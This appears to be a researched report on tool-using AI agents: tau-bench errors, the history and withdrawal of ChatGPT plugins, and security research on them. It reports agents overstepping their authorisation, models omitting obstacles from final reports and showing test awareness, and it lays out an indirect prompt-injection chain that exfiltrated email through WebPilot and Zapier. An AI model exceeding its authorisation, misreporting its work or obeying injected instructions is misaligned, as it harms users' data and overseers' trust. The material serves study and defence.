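| Wrong inputs | Choosing the wrong replacement lamp | Yes |
| Misread result | Telling a colleague that an order's status is unchanged | Only if it affects the database or a required fact |
| Broken policy | Making a change without asking for confirmation | Only if the outcome is also wrong |
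| Unnecessary call | Looking up products that have nothing to do with the request | No |
| Unreported problem | Leaving out that a file was missing | Only if the task requires that fact |

One mistake can lead to another, as in a second retail task where the customer wanted a less bright desk lamp, preferably one that plugs into the wall. The tool's result included a suitable lamp that was in stock, but GPT-4o missed it and recommended a different one. The customer accepted without checking. Yao and colleagues class this as a wrong input, though the agent had called the right tool and misread its result.

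Models can also invent inputs, much as they invent facts in closed-book answers. GPT-4o made an average of 0.46 calls per retail task with a nonexistent customer, product, order or item ID, compared with 2.08 for GPT-3.5. These mistakes are among the least dangerous because the database returns an error when it can't find the record, and the agent can try again, whereas a real ID for the wrong item doesn't trigger an error.

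Tau-bench also removed the policy from the prompt to see how much the models relied on it. GPT-4o's retail score fell by only 4.4 points, which suggests that it had completed most of those tasks by common sense. Its airline score fell by 22.4 points, to 10.8%, because common sense can't supply rules such as how many free bags a silver member gets in each cabin.

Unnecessary calls waste time and money, and they expose data the task doesn't require. Tau-bench lets an agent make any number of lookups within a limit of 30 actions. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 191 long tasks to measure this waste. For each task, people mapped out the evidence an agent might legitimately need. A call earns credit if it obtains some of that evidence or prepares for a call that does. Every model gets the same tools, so differences in waste should come from the models.

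### Newer tests and larger sets of tools

GPT-4o led the 2024 comparison of 12 models with 61.2% in the retail tasks and 35.2% in the airline tasks, but much stronger models have since replaced it. A later version of the benchmark, τ²-bench, added technical support for mobile phones, in which the customer has tools too. The agent can't operate the customer's phone, so it has to explain what to do and work from what the customer reports. Another version, τ-trait, added telehealth and customers with more varied personalities, according to *CAST* (2026).

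High scores on these tests warrant some caution. *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version of tau-bench, reports that the original still contains faulty tasks after revisions. Some are impossible, and others have more than one correct outcome. The paper also says that the way tau-bench combines scores overestimates some models.

Another weakness is the use of simulated customers, which *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues are unreliable substitutes for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) tested this directly by putting people in the customer's place on all 165 tasks, with the same agent and scoring, and found that they behaved differently from simulated customers. A score of 90% with simulated customers therefore doesn't mean that an agent would satisfy nine in ten real customers.

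The number of tools has also grown. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which adds customers' emotions, has 173 tools, compared with 28 in tau-bench, and its tasks require an average of 6.5 calls instead of 3.0. The number of tools an agent chooses from at one time has grown less. Tau-bench splits its 28 tools between two businesses, so an agent sees 13 or 15 at a time, while the 173 tools cover ten areas, or about 17 per area.

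For the same reason, comparing scores across these benchmarks can't show how accuracy changes as developers offer a model more tools. The tasks, the customers and the number of calls also differ. A fair experiment would keep the tasks fixed and add tools that none of them needed. OpenAI advises developers to start with fewer than 20 tools.

In the 2024 retail tests, GPT-4o cost $0.38 per task, and 95.9% of that was for input text, mainly the policy and the tool definitions. Prices have fallen a lot since then, but unused tools still add to the cost. Extra tools also give an agent more ways to take actions that nobody requested.

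### Exceeding authorisation without an attacker

An agent asked to draft a follow-up email might already have the contact details it needs, but search a manager's mailbox anyway because it has a tool to do so and the extra information would improve the draft. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) calls this authorisation drift. The paper defines an agent's authorisation by four limits: the data it may access, the tools it may use, the scope of the task, and how long it may continue. An agent drifts if any of its calls crosses one of these limits without an attacker's prompting.

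They built 648 tasks in seven areas, including finance, security and office work. Each task has a legitimate route to completion and a tempting shortcut that the agent isn't authorised to take. Tool results contain details that make the shortcut look like a natural next step, but don't tell the agent to take it. A program counted a run as drifting if the agent made any call on a list of violations. A separate model judged whether the agent had finished the task. The researchers tested 13 models, including these:

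| Model | Finished the task | Exceeded authorisation | Finished without exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 92.5% | 60.5% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 57.1% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 91.9% | 43.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 90.3% | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

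Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would rank first on an ordinary test of task success, but it finished more than 25 points behind Ministral-3-14B when only runs that stayed within bounds counted. Llama-4-Maverick rarely went out of bounds but also completed few tasks.

Most of the overstepping was avoidable: in 86% of the tasks analysed, at least one run finished the job without overstepping a limit. It was also consistent, so running the agent again would seldom have helped. On tasks where the three worst models overstepped at least once in four attempts, they did so in 83–86% of attempts on average.

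The most common violation was collecting too much data, usually in the first half of a run. Later in a run, agents tended to expand the task or continue past its end. Cao and colleagues suggest limiting searches early in a run and checking later whether the task is already complete. They also tried software that makes a model plan its steps before carrying them out. This cut Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's drift rate from 61% to 8%, but among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that finished the task fell from 94% to 23%.

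These rates don't measure how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately selected tasks where agents were prone to take shortcuts, accepting a task only if this happened in at least two of eight trial runs. Some of the limits were unwritten professional norms that reasonable people could dispute. When a person audited 20 of the tasks, the legitimate route was feasible in only 70%. On the other hand, the program missed any violation that wasn't on its list.

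It's also unclear whether more capable models will keep overstepping more. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the largest Qwen model drifted less than several smaller ones. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This is a single test by the model's maker, but it suggests that training can reduce the problem without making a model less capable.

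### Obstacles missing from the final report

An agent can stay within its limits and still mislead the user about what it did. If someone asks for a summary of five contracts and one file is missing, the agent might summarise the other four and present the result as complete. The user has little reason to look for the gap, especially if the summary is good.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

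OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the accompanying safety document, calls the behaviour "blocker deception". The name suggests intent, but a user who relies on an incomplete summary has the same problem whether or not the omission was deliberate. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz is less reassured than OpenAI by the similar scores on the other tests. He expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, and points out that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

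Software can catch some omissions without relying on the agent's report. If a tool returned "file not found", the call log contains the error, and the product can show it to the user. Omissions are harder to catch when the agent never tried to open the file, because the log contains no error.

### When the error has already changed something

A false closed-book answer about a shop's exchange rules does not change the customer's order. In the failed keyboard exchange, the agent had already changed the order before anyone could see the mistake. The customer had the right keyboard on the way, but the tool would no longer exchange the thermostat.

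Under tau-bench's policies, an agent can't undo several actions. Once it changes the items in a pending order, it can no longer modify or cancel that order. It can add checked bags to a flight booking but can't remove them, so an agent that misreads a request for one bag as two costs the passenger an extra $50.

Tool errors are easier to trace and correct because calls leave a record. If an airline discovers that its agent has misapplied a baggage rule, it can search for the affected bookings and correct them. It would have more trouble finding everyone who had acted on a wrong answer in a chat.

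Asking for approval before each change also helps, but only if the person approving can spot the mistake. The customer had approved the change in both failed exchanges described above.

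## ChatGPT plugins, 2023 to 2024: how they worked and why they were withdrawn

On 23 March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins, a programme that let other companies add their own tools to ChatGPT, which until then had answered closed-book. It shut the programme down about a year later.

### The first partners and the risks OpenAI expected

OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), lists twelve companies that had built the first plugins. Users could turn to Expedia and Kayak for travel searches, OpenTable for restaurant reservations, Instacart for groceries, Klarna and Shopify for shopping, and Wolfram for calculations. The other companies were FiscalNote, Milo, Slack, Speak and Zapier. Zapier's plugin could pass requests to programs such as Gmail and Google Sheets.

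OpenAI also built a web browser that searched through Microsoft's Bing, and code interpreter, which let the model write and run Python programs to help with mathematics, data analysis and converting files. It also published the code for a retrieval plugin, which an organisation could run on its own computers to let ChatGPT search its files, notes or emails.

OpenAI presented plugins as a remedy for the limits of closed-book answers. They would act as the model's "eyes and ears" and carry out limited actions at a user's request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called them "very experimental still", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT plugins are publishers' worst nightmare*.

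Before the launch, OpenAI had staff and outside testers attack the system. They found that plugins without safeguards could carry out prompt injection, send spam and fraudulent emails, bypass safety restrictions, or misuse information that ChatGPT sent them.

OpenAI's own tools had the strictest safeguards. The browser could send only GET requests, which retrieve pages, so it couldn't submit forms. OpenAI acknowledged that this reduced the risks but didn't eliminate them. The browser also followed robots.txt, a file where website owners list pages that automated visitors should not access. Code interpreter ran programs in an isolated environment with no internet access.

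Other companies' plugins couldn't work under those limits because they had to exchange data with outside servers and sometimes change something there. OpenAI instead reviewed each plugin, required the user's confirmation for some actions, and released the programme gradually. It first gave access to a small group of developers and subscribers from a waitlist. On 12 May, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, the company began opening plugins and browsing to all ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month. They could choose from more than 70 plugins at that point, according to Analytics Drift's *OpenAI Rolling Out ChatGPT Plugins to Plus Users*.

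### From a question to a list of flights

A plugin ran on its developer's own server rather than on OpenAI's, and the developer published two text files describing it. The first, the manifest, gave the plugin's name, descriptions and login method, and linked to the second. The second file specified the plugin's API (application programming interface), the part of a service that takes requests from other programs. It listed each request the server would accept and the data each one needed. A company could describe an API it already had, so a plugin didn't necessarily require much new code.

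Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, studied the files of 268 plugins that were in the store on 6 June 2023. They print simplified versions of Kayak's files, including these entries:

| File | Entry | What Kayak wrote, in brief | What the model used it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest | `description_for_model` | Searches flights, stays and rental cars, or suggests trips within a budget | Deciding whether the plugin suited the question |
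| Specification | `/search/flight` | Searches a route on certain dates | Choosing which request to make |
| Specification | `origin` | Where the flight starts, approximated if missing | Filling in the request |

A plugin's manifest held one description for people and another for the model. Kayak's two descriptions were nearly identical, but a developer could use up to 8,000 characters in the second to tell the model when and how to use the plugin.

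In Fast Company Middle East's *ChatGPT plug-ins aren't worth paying for*, the journalist Jared Newman describes asking ChatGPT for "flights from Cincinnati to Vermont on December 1" with Kayak's plugin turned on. The files, together with the account by Iqbal and colleagues, show how ChatGPT handled such a request.

When a user enabled a plugin, ChatGPT's software added to the prompt a description of the plugin written for the model and the list of available requests. This message was "invisible to end users", according to a passage of OpenAI's documentation that a developer quoted in the forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*.

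After the user typed the question, the model used the description to decide whether to call the plugin or answer from its weights. Here it picked the flight search and filled in the inputs, such as Cincinnati for the origin. ChatGPT could also send details the user hadn't typed, such as their country and state.

Kayak's server then ran the search, and Newman received a list of five flights. The list left out the cheapest flight, which had two stops and would have saved about $100, and it included nothing from Delta, whose prices and times were competitive. Newman couldn't tell from the reply whether Kayak had failed to send those flights or the model had omitted them.

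Each flight had a "Book Now" link, which took Newman to Kayak's ordinary search results instead of a booking page. Users of Instacart's plugin also had to finish on the company's website. Zhuang's *Introducing the Instacart Plugin for ChatGPT* gives the example of a parent who has chicken and pasta and asks for a child-friendly meal and a list of what else to buy. ChatGPT suggested a meal, the user added the missing ingredients to an Instacart cart in a few clicks, and a new browser window opened for placing the order.

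This arrangement limited the damage a mistake could do, because the customer saw the cart before paying, but it also meant that the plugin saved less work. When OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman demonstrated the Instacart plugin in a TED talk, he said the traditional interface was "still very valuable" because people could click through it, according to a transcript quoted in *What if ChatGPT had free access to the Internet?* (Fortuna, 2023).

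For plugins that changed something, OpenAI's documentation required developers to add a confirmation step before any POST request, which submits data to a server. Kayak's flight search also used a POST request, although it only looked up information.

### Three plugins per conversation

A user could enable at most three plugins in a conversation. One reply in *Enable more than 3 plugins?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, attributes the limit to context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

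The limit of three plugins at a time was plausibly due to the size of the model's context. Most GPT-4 users at the time had a context of 8,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process (Kahn, 2023, *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout*, *Fortune*). At roughly four characters per token, a plugin description of the maximum length took up about 2,000 tokens. Three of them would have filled three-quarters of the context before the user typed anything, and the lists of requests needed space too. Most plugins probably used far less, since Kayak's description was under 100 characters long, but OpenAI had to set a limit that worked for the longest descriptions.

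Another participant in the thread thought the limit also prevented confusion between plugins. This user found that ChatGPT often mixed up Zapier with similar plugins, and had to tell it which one to use. Companies had a commercial interest in which plugin ChatGPT chose. When Iqbal and colleagues enabled Expedia, Trip.com and Klook together and asked about travel, ChatGPT sent the requests to Expedia without asking which service they preferred.

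The three-plugin limit also undermined the idea that the model would find the right tool by itself, because a user with ten plugins installed had to guess which three a conversation would need. According to MIT Sloan's guide for its teaching staff, users could select plugins only at the start of a new chat and only in a desktop browser.

### Reviewing programs on other people's servers

OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them in its store. In its early guidance, which the Chinese tutorial *插件安全审查流程* ("Plugin safety review process") reproduces in English, OpenAI aimed for plugins to be safe, useful and pleasant to use. Staff did most of the review by hand, in batches, and developers could expect an answer 14 days after a batch closed. OpenAI gave priority to "magical" plugins, such as those that searched a user's own documents or worked well together, for example by letting ChatGPT combine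 flight, hotel and restaurant searches to plan a weekend. Only a limited number of developers could use a plugin before OpenAI approved it, and OpenAI could also ban plugins.

Iqbal and colleagues list many of OpenAI's rules for plugins. Plugins had to encrypt their connection to ChatGPT, follow OpenAI's content policy, and make users log in if the plugin acted on their behalf. ChatGPT would contact only the plugin's own web domain. It identified users to the plugin by a code that expired within a day, which made it harder for a company to track someone across conversations. The researchers considered these rules a good start but insufficient, and doubted OpenAI fully enforced them.

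Some developers found the review process opaque. In *Plugin Declined by Trust and Safety Team with no additional note*, one developer reports a rejection after seven days without a response. The message gave no reason, and according to the developer's records, the reviewers had never used the plugin. This is only the developer's account, and the reviewers may have rejected the plugin based on its description alone.

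Approval also could not ensure that a plugin would keep behaving the same way. OpenAI could read the manifest and the specification and try the plugin out, but the program ran on the developer's server, where the developer could change it at any time. OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed, and it could check the two files for changes, but it had no comparable way to detect that the server now handled the same request differently.

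When developers submitted a new version of an approved plugin, its status switched to unverified and the store showed a red shield. Some users thought this meant OpenAI had found the plugin dangerous, so they uninstalled it. In *Plugin review status is causing lots of confusion*, one forum member proposed that OpenAI keep offering the approved version until it had checked the new one. Another replied that this couldn't work, because a saved copy of the specification would produce errors if the developer had already changed the server. This member added that the system was meant to prompt such uninstalls, since nobody had yet checked the new version. Iqbal and colleagues suggested that platforms host plugins' code themselves so that they could review every update before it ran.

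### The browsing pause of July 2023

Users of OpenAI's own browsing tool discovered that they could give ChatGPT the address of a paywalled newspaper article and get the text. TechRadar's *ChatGPT pulls plug on Bing integration after people used it to bypass paywalls* reports one user's explanation that some paywalls only cover an article the site has already sent to the browser, so a program that reads the page's code can still see the text. Publishers could block ChatGPT completely with robots.txt, but that would also have blocked it from pages they were happy to share.

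OpenAI switched browsing off on 3 July 2023, less than two months after opening it to all Plus subscribers. It said the tool could "occasionally display content in ways we don't want", for example by supplying a page's full text when a user asked for it. In a help article quoted in CMSWire's *OpenAI disables ChatGPT Bing web browser plugin*, the company added that it wanted to "do right by content owners".

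OpenAI's explanation didn't mention paywalls, but the example fits what users had been doing. The Decoder's *OpenAI disables ChatGPT browsing with clumsy justification* found the reasoning weak because many other tools for getting past paywalls were freely available. TechRadar pointed to the lawsuits OpenAI faced at the time. Legal caution is a reasonable guess, though OpenAI didn't give it as a reason.

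The pause lasted 86 days and angered subscribers, some of whom said that browsing was the only reason they paid. OpenAI began restoring the tool on 27 September, now with direct links to sources, and took it out of beta on 17 October. Code interpreter, renamed Advanced Data Analysis, also became a regular part of the product. The two tools that OpenAI had built itself remained after the plugin programme ended.

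### How OpenAI closed the programme

On 6 November 2023, at its first developer conference, OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users could set up with their own instructions and files. Custom GPTs could also call outside services through "actions". The same day, OpenAI removed plugins from ChatGPT's main screen, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs*. Plugins still worked, but Logan Kilpatrick, OpenAI's head of developer relations, hinted that they would eventually become actions, as Vumetric's *OpenAI confirms it's not killing off ChatGPT plugins for now* (2023) reported.

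Shortly before Christmas, OpenAI emailed plugin developers and encouraged them to build GPTs instead. Several posted "RIP Plugins" in response. Kilpatrick replied to one that plugins "aren't going away yet", and predicted that most people would switch once the GPT store opened. The store opened on 10 January 2024, together with a new subscription called ChatGPT Team. In *Plugins not available on Team plan*, a customer describes upgrading to Team and finding that plugins had disappeared without warning.

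According to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's forum, users could no longer install plugins or start conversations with them from 19 March 2024, and existing plugin conversations ended on 9 April. Zapier, one of the twelve original partners, gave its customers the same dates, though one line of its notice lists 1 March as the end date for new conversations.

OpenAI's closing notice put the number of plugins in the store at slightly more than 1,000, which is the best figure available. Newman found more than 700 in the store, and MIT Sloan later counted over 1,000. Gizmodo wrote that developers had built "thousands" but didn't give a source, and it may have been including plugins that never reached the store.

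### Custom GPTs as the official reason

In its closing notice, OpenAI wrote that it was ending plugins because users and builders had adopted custom GPTs. It compared the about 1,000 plugins in the plugin store with the hundreds of thousands of GPTs already in the new store.

This is direct evidence of OpenAI's reasoning, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Creating a plugin took programming, a server and OpenAI's approval, whereas anyone with a paid account could create a GPT by chatting with ChatGPT. One would expect a hundredfold difference in numbers from that alone. Many GPTs also consisted only of instructions and files, so they didn't replace a connection to a service such as Kayak. OpenAI's notice didn't include figures for how many people used either product.

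The order of events also suggests that the popularity of GPTs was not the whole explanation. OpenAI took plugins off the main screen on the day it announced GPTs, before the public had adopted any, and it sent the email to developers before the GPT Store existed. It was therefore steering people away from plugins before it knew whether GPTs would be popular. Their popularity may still have determined when plugins closed.

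Later writers agree that plugins did poorly but disagree about how well GPTs did. Every's *Vibe Check* (2025) calls GPTs "significantly more popular than plugins". Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI's Nick Turley on transforming ChatGPT into an operating system*, groups plugins with the GPT Store as products that "didn't exactly take off". Neither source gives usage figures.

### Altman's reported remark

In May 2023, Altman met about 20 developers in London. One of them, Raza Habib, the head of a software company called Humanloop, published an account of the meeting, *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* (Habib, 2023), which he later took down at OpenAI's request. In the surviving text, Habib wrote that the usage of plugins other than browsing suggested that they didn't have product-market fit yet, meaning that not enough people wanted them and kept using them. He reported Altman as saying that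 many companies had thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT, when they really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps.

It isn't certain that Altman said plugins "don't have PMF" (product-market fit). Habib put the phrase in quotation marks in a heading, and Gizmodo presents it as a direct quotation. In Kahn's version, however, Altman said that OpenAI was still working out how subscribers wanted to use plugins, and Habib concluded that plugins probably lacked product-market fit.

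The reference to usage is important regardless of who chose the words, because OpenAI had figures that outsiders didn't. But OpenAI had begun opening plugins to all Plus subscribers only about two weeks before the meeting, and it kept the programme going for another ten months. The remark is therefore good evidence that the first users showed little interest, but weaker evidence about why OpenAI closed the store the following spring.

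Willison's habits fit Habib's account. In a June 2023 note titled *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, he wrote that he used browsing and code interpreter every day but hadn't stuck with any plugin from an outside developer. He was commenting on an essay of the same name by Rickard (2023), who suggested that GPT-4 chose the wrong plugins or couldn't reliably make several calls in a row, and that for many tasks a few clicks on a website were easier than a chat. Rickard offered these as hypotheses, and the tau-bench results from a year later make the one about reliability more plausible.

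### Hard to find and awkward to use

There is good evidence that plugins were inconvenient. To use them, Newman had to turn on a setting, then choose a plugin mode at the start of every conversation. The store listed plugins under Popular, New and All. Popular contained 16 of the 700 or so plugins, and users could narrow down the rest only by searching.

The results often weren't worth the effort. Newman asked DoorDash's plugin for chicken wings near Blue Ash, a suburb of Cincinnati, with delivery in under an hour. Only one of the top five restaurants it suggested served wings, while DoorDash's own website listed many nearby that specialised in them. A video-summary plugin from the Popular list returned only a link to upgrade to a newer version. Newman concluded that most people would be better off using the website or app behind the plugin directly.

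This was one journalist's test of a few plugins, but MIT Sloan's staff also had "limited success" with plugins that read PDF files. Most of these plugins required users to upload the document to another website and paste a link into ChatGPT. By the time MIT Sloan wrote its guide, ChatGPT could read PDFs directly, so the guide recommended doing that instead. Gizmodo reports that the update that added this feature made many developers' products useless.

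These accounts show why someone might have stopped using plugins. That the same problems led OpenAI to withdraw them is an inference, since OpenAI didn't blame the store or the settings in its notice. The inference is convincing because the inconvenience would help explain the low usage that Habib reported. Competition from ChatGPT's own features probably contributed as well. When OpenAI tried third-party apps again in 2025, it made them part of ordinary conversations and no longer confined them to a separate store.

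### Security as a possible reason

Researchers found serious vulnerabilities in plugins during 2023, and Gizmodo suggested that security concerns may have been part of OpenAI's reason for favouring GPTs. It cited no statement from OpenAI to support this, and OpenAI's closing notice didn't mention security.

The replacement's design makes security less likely to have been the main reason for the withdrawal. Iqbal and colleagues point out that actions in custom GPTs had a similar structure to plugins, and OpenAI told developers by email that much of the setup was the same. The developer still ran the service on its own server, and the model still used the developer's description to decide when to call it. OpenAI may have fixed individual flaws during the move, but it kept the arrangement that had made many of them possible.

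## What security researchers found in ChatGPT plugins

Security researchers started testing plugins within weeks of the launch. They found faults in how the model handled text, in how OpenAI connected plugins to ChatGPT, in developers' login systems and in the review that was supposed to catch bad plugins. Nearly all of this work shows what an attacker could have done, and none of it identifies anyone who was robbed or spied on through a plugin.

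### Hostile text before plugins

Greshake and colleagues published the first version of their paper on indirect prompt injection a month before OpenAI announced plugins. They tried the attack on Microsoft's GPT-4-powered Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and applications they had built themselves.

Bing Chat could read the page a user had open from a sidebar in the Edge browser. Instructions on that page changed Bing Chat's behaviour even when the user couldn't see them. An attacker could attract victims by getting the page to rank highly in search results. The attacker could also use a short instruction to make the model fetch a longer one from another address, which would leave less for a filter to catch on the first page.

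An attacker could give the model a false claim to promote without spelling out every step. The model sometimes searched for evidence to support the claim and misdescribed what it found. Greshake and colleagues add that users' follow-up questions, such as "why do you say so?", may have prompted these searches, so it's unclear how much the model did on its own.

Assistants with more tools would be open to worse attacks. One that could read and send email might follow instructions in a hostile message and forward it to other people, spreading it like a computer worm. A plugin that saved conversations might also save the hostile text and return it to the model in a later session.

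### A stolen email in a web address

Johann Rehberger, who writes the security blog Embrace The Red, first saw one plugin's output trigger another plugin when he had ChatGPT open a web page. Text on the page made ChatGPT search for flights through the Expedia plugin, which wasted a little time but did no other harm.

In May 2023 he repeated the trick with Zapier's plugin, which could read a user's email. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* sets out the chain:

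1. The user asks ChatGPT to open a page with WebPilot, a browsing plugin.
2. WebPilot returns the page's text, which includes the attacker's instructions.
3. The model follows them and calls Zapier, which fetches the user's latest email.
4. The model summarises the email and adds the summary to the end of a web address on the attacker's server.
5. The model asks WebPilot to open that address, and the request delivers the summary to the attacker.

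Both plugins worked as their developers intended, and together they met all three conditions for data theft on Willison's checklist. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called the attack the first working example he had seen of one that took private data through ChatGPT plugins.

Security specialists call a program in ChatGPT's position a confused deputy. The user had authorised Zapier to read the mailbox and ChatGPT to call Zapier. The attacker had no authority, but could use the user's authority by getting ChatGPT to make the call. Web browsers have a similar weakness called cross-site request forgery, in which a page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another system, such as the visitor's home router. Rehberger named the plugin version cross plugin request forgery. The danger in browsers comes mainly from commands that change something, but with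 plugins reading is dangerous too, because the model can pass what it reads to the attacker. A rule that requires confirmation only before changes would therefore not stop the Zapier attack.

Zapier quickly added a confirmation step that required the user to be logged in. According to Embrace The Red, without the login requirement an attacker could tell ChatGPT to open the confirmation link in the chat.

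OpenAI was slower to act. On 9 April, Rehberger had reported that images in replies could leak private data through their web addresses. OpenAI told him that displaying such images was a feature and that it planned no changes. On 13 June, in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that a tool's output can instruct the model to do things the user didn't intend, and said it was working on the problem. It advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to ask users before any action with real consequences. The advice about trusted tools is hard to apply to a browsing plugin such as WebPilot, which could be trustworthy and still return a page containing malicious instructions.

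### What users, plugins and the platform could do to each other

Greshake and colleagues mostly considered outside attackers. Iqbal and colleagues considered attacks by the participants themselves: the user, the plugin with its developer, and the platform (OpenAI and its model), which carried almost every message between the other two. They assumed that none of the three could trust the others, and that an outsider might take over any of them.

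The three researchers started their list of attacks with those that earlier researchers had found on websites, phones and smart-home devices, keeping the ones that a user, plugin or platform could carry out. They then looked for new ones with attack trees, diagrams that begin with an attacker's goal and branch into the ways of reaching it. They considered what each participant could do and how it could misuse that ability. They revised the list over two months of meetings.

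The researchers also checked their list of possible attacks against the 268 plugins whose files they had collected, plus a few later ones. For each plugin, they noted what it did, whether it linked to other accounts and what data it collected. If a plugin looked capable of an attack on the list, they installed it and tried the relevant feature. They changed the list when this turned up a new kind of attack or showed that a suspected one wouldn't work.

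The result has 16 goals that an attacker might pursue. These are the ones for which the researchers found the most plugins, plus the most severe:

| Attacker's goal | Plugins capable of it |
|---|---|
| Manipulate users | 37 |
| Collect users' data | 35 |
| Take over a user's account on another service | 27 |
| Capture all requests on a topic | 14 |
| Capture requests meant for another plugin | 12 |
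| Take over the ChatGPT session | 6 |
| Take over a user's computer | 2 |

The table lists plugins that had the capability to carry out an attack. Iqbal and colleagues launched no attacks and proved no bad intent, and some plugins needed that capability to do their job. AutoInfra1 and ChatSSHPlug, for example, helped people manage servers through ChatGPT. ChatSSHPlug asked users for a password or private key. A dishonest developer, or someone who broke into the developer's systems, could have used it to take over the server, though nobody showed that this had happened.

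Another risk was impersonation. The store listed two plugins called Upskillr with the same code but different owners. Only one owner's website offered anything resembling the plugin's service. The other owner's plugin didn't respond when the researchers tried it, and they couldn't tell whether its owner meant harm.

The researchers observed other problems in ChatGPT itself, which is stronger evidence. A plugin called AMZPRO wrote product descriptions for Amazon, and its own description included an instruction to always reply in English. ChatGPT normally answered in the user's language, but with AMZPRO enabled, it answered an Urdu request in English without having called the plugin. The harm was minor, but it shows that a company could change how ChatGPT behaved in conversations unrelated to its product. Nothing in the shared prompt limited an instruction to the plugin it came from.

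The same missing boundary also exposed private details. In one test, the researchers gave ChatGPT a name, email address, date of birth and health problems, then asked it to arrange travel through a plugin called Magic. ChatGPT sent Magic all of these details. Magic's developer had tried to limit the data by writing in the plugin's description that the model didn't need to ask for personal information such as a name or email address. The model didn't ask for any, but the wording didn't stop it from passing on what it already had.

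ChatGPT may invent facts even when it calls a plugin. Iqbal and colleagues enabled two shopping plugins, Uniket and Tira, and asked for shoes. ChatGPT contacted both and listed the same products for each, but the links to Tira's shop didn't work, and Tira sold beauty products. The researchers think the model made up Tira's results, although they couldn't rule out a fault in Tira's software. If they are right, ChatGPT attributed closed-book output to a real shop, which is more misleading than inventing the same results without a tool.

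Some users couldn't choose which company received their request. Companies could influence ChatGPT's choice only through the paragraph they wrote to describe their plugin. Lexi Shopper's description mentioned Amazon, and ChatGPT sent the plugin a request about Amazon though the user hadn't asked for a third-party service. Expedia wrote in its description that ChatGPT should always use its plugin for any travel question, which may explain why ChatGPT chose it over Trip.com and Klook in the test described earlier.

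### Broken account links

On 13 March 2024, six days before OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations, Salt Security (2024) reported three flaws in how plugins connected to users' accounts. Its research team, Salt Labs, had found them in the summer of 2023. Salt Security sells API security products, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the dangers, but the flaws were real and the companies responsible fixed them.

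All three flaws involved the exchange of login codes. Plugins commonly used OAuth, a standard that lets one service use an account on another without learning the password. The user approves the connection on a web page, which sends a temporary code back through the user's browser. The service that requested the connection exchanges this code for continuing access. The code is valuable for a short time, and the software at each end has to check whose code it is and where it is being sent.

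When ChatGPT itself received a code for a new plugin, it installed the plugin without checking that the user had asked for it. An attacker could start installing a malicious plugin, stop before the last step and send the resulting link to a victim. According to SecurityWeek, the victim only had to click the link and didn't have to confirm anything. The plugin would then be in the victim's ChatGPT with the attacker's credentials. SecurityWeek writes that the plugin would get any message the victim typed, while Salt says only that ChatGPT *may* forward any message. Salt's version fits better with how plugins worked, since the model's output determined what was sent. But a malicious developer could write a plugin description as broad as Expedia's.

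The most serious flaw was in PluginLab, a framework that companies used to build plugins. It didn't properly check who was requesting a code for an account, so an attacker could submit another user's ID and receive that user's code without the user clicking on anything. One affected plugin was AskTheCode, which connected ChatGPT to GitHub, where programmers store source code. An attacker could have used it to reach a company's private repositories.

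In several other plugins, the developer's software didn't check the address it sent the code to. Salt demonstrated this with Charts, a plugin by Kesem AI. If a victim clicked a doctored link, the code went to the attacker, who could use it to take over the victim's plugin account.

Programmers had been making mistakes like these since long before ChatGPT, and a plugin for an ordinary calendar program could have had the same faults. The model played no part in any of the three, so a more capable one would not have prevented them. The ordinary fixes are to confirm that the person finishing an installation is the one who started it, check a user's identity before issuing a code, and send codes only to addresses registered in advance. Even perfect account links would not have stopped Rehberger's attack, in which Zapier correctly identified the user and handed over the email.

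With plugins, such a mistake could occur in more places and expose more. Each developer had to build a login system or use an existing one, and a fault in a shared framework such as PluginLab could affect every plugin built on it.

Salt reported the flaws to OpenAI and the developers before publishing. Salt says they fixed them all quickly and that it found no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaws. SecurityWeek says only that the fixes came sometime in the months after the summer of 2023.

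### When the service itself is dishonest

The attacks described so far aim to get data or control. A company that runs a tool could also return false results. Zhao, Khazanchi and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Attacks on Third-Party APIs of Large Language Models*, using GPT-3.5-turbo and an early version of Gemini. The models answered questions using weather, Wikipedia and news services, and the researchers altered the results before they reached the models.

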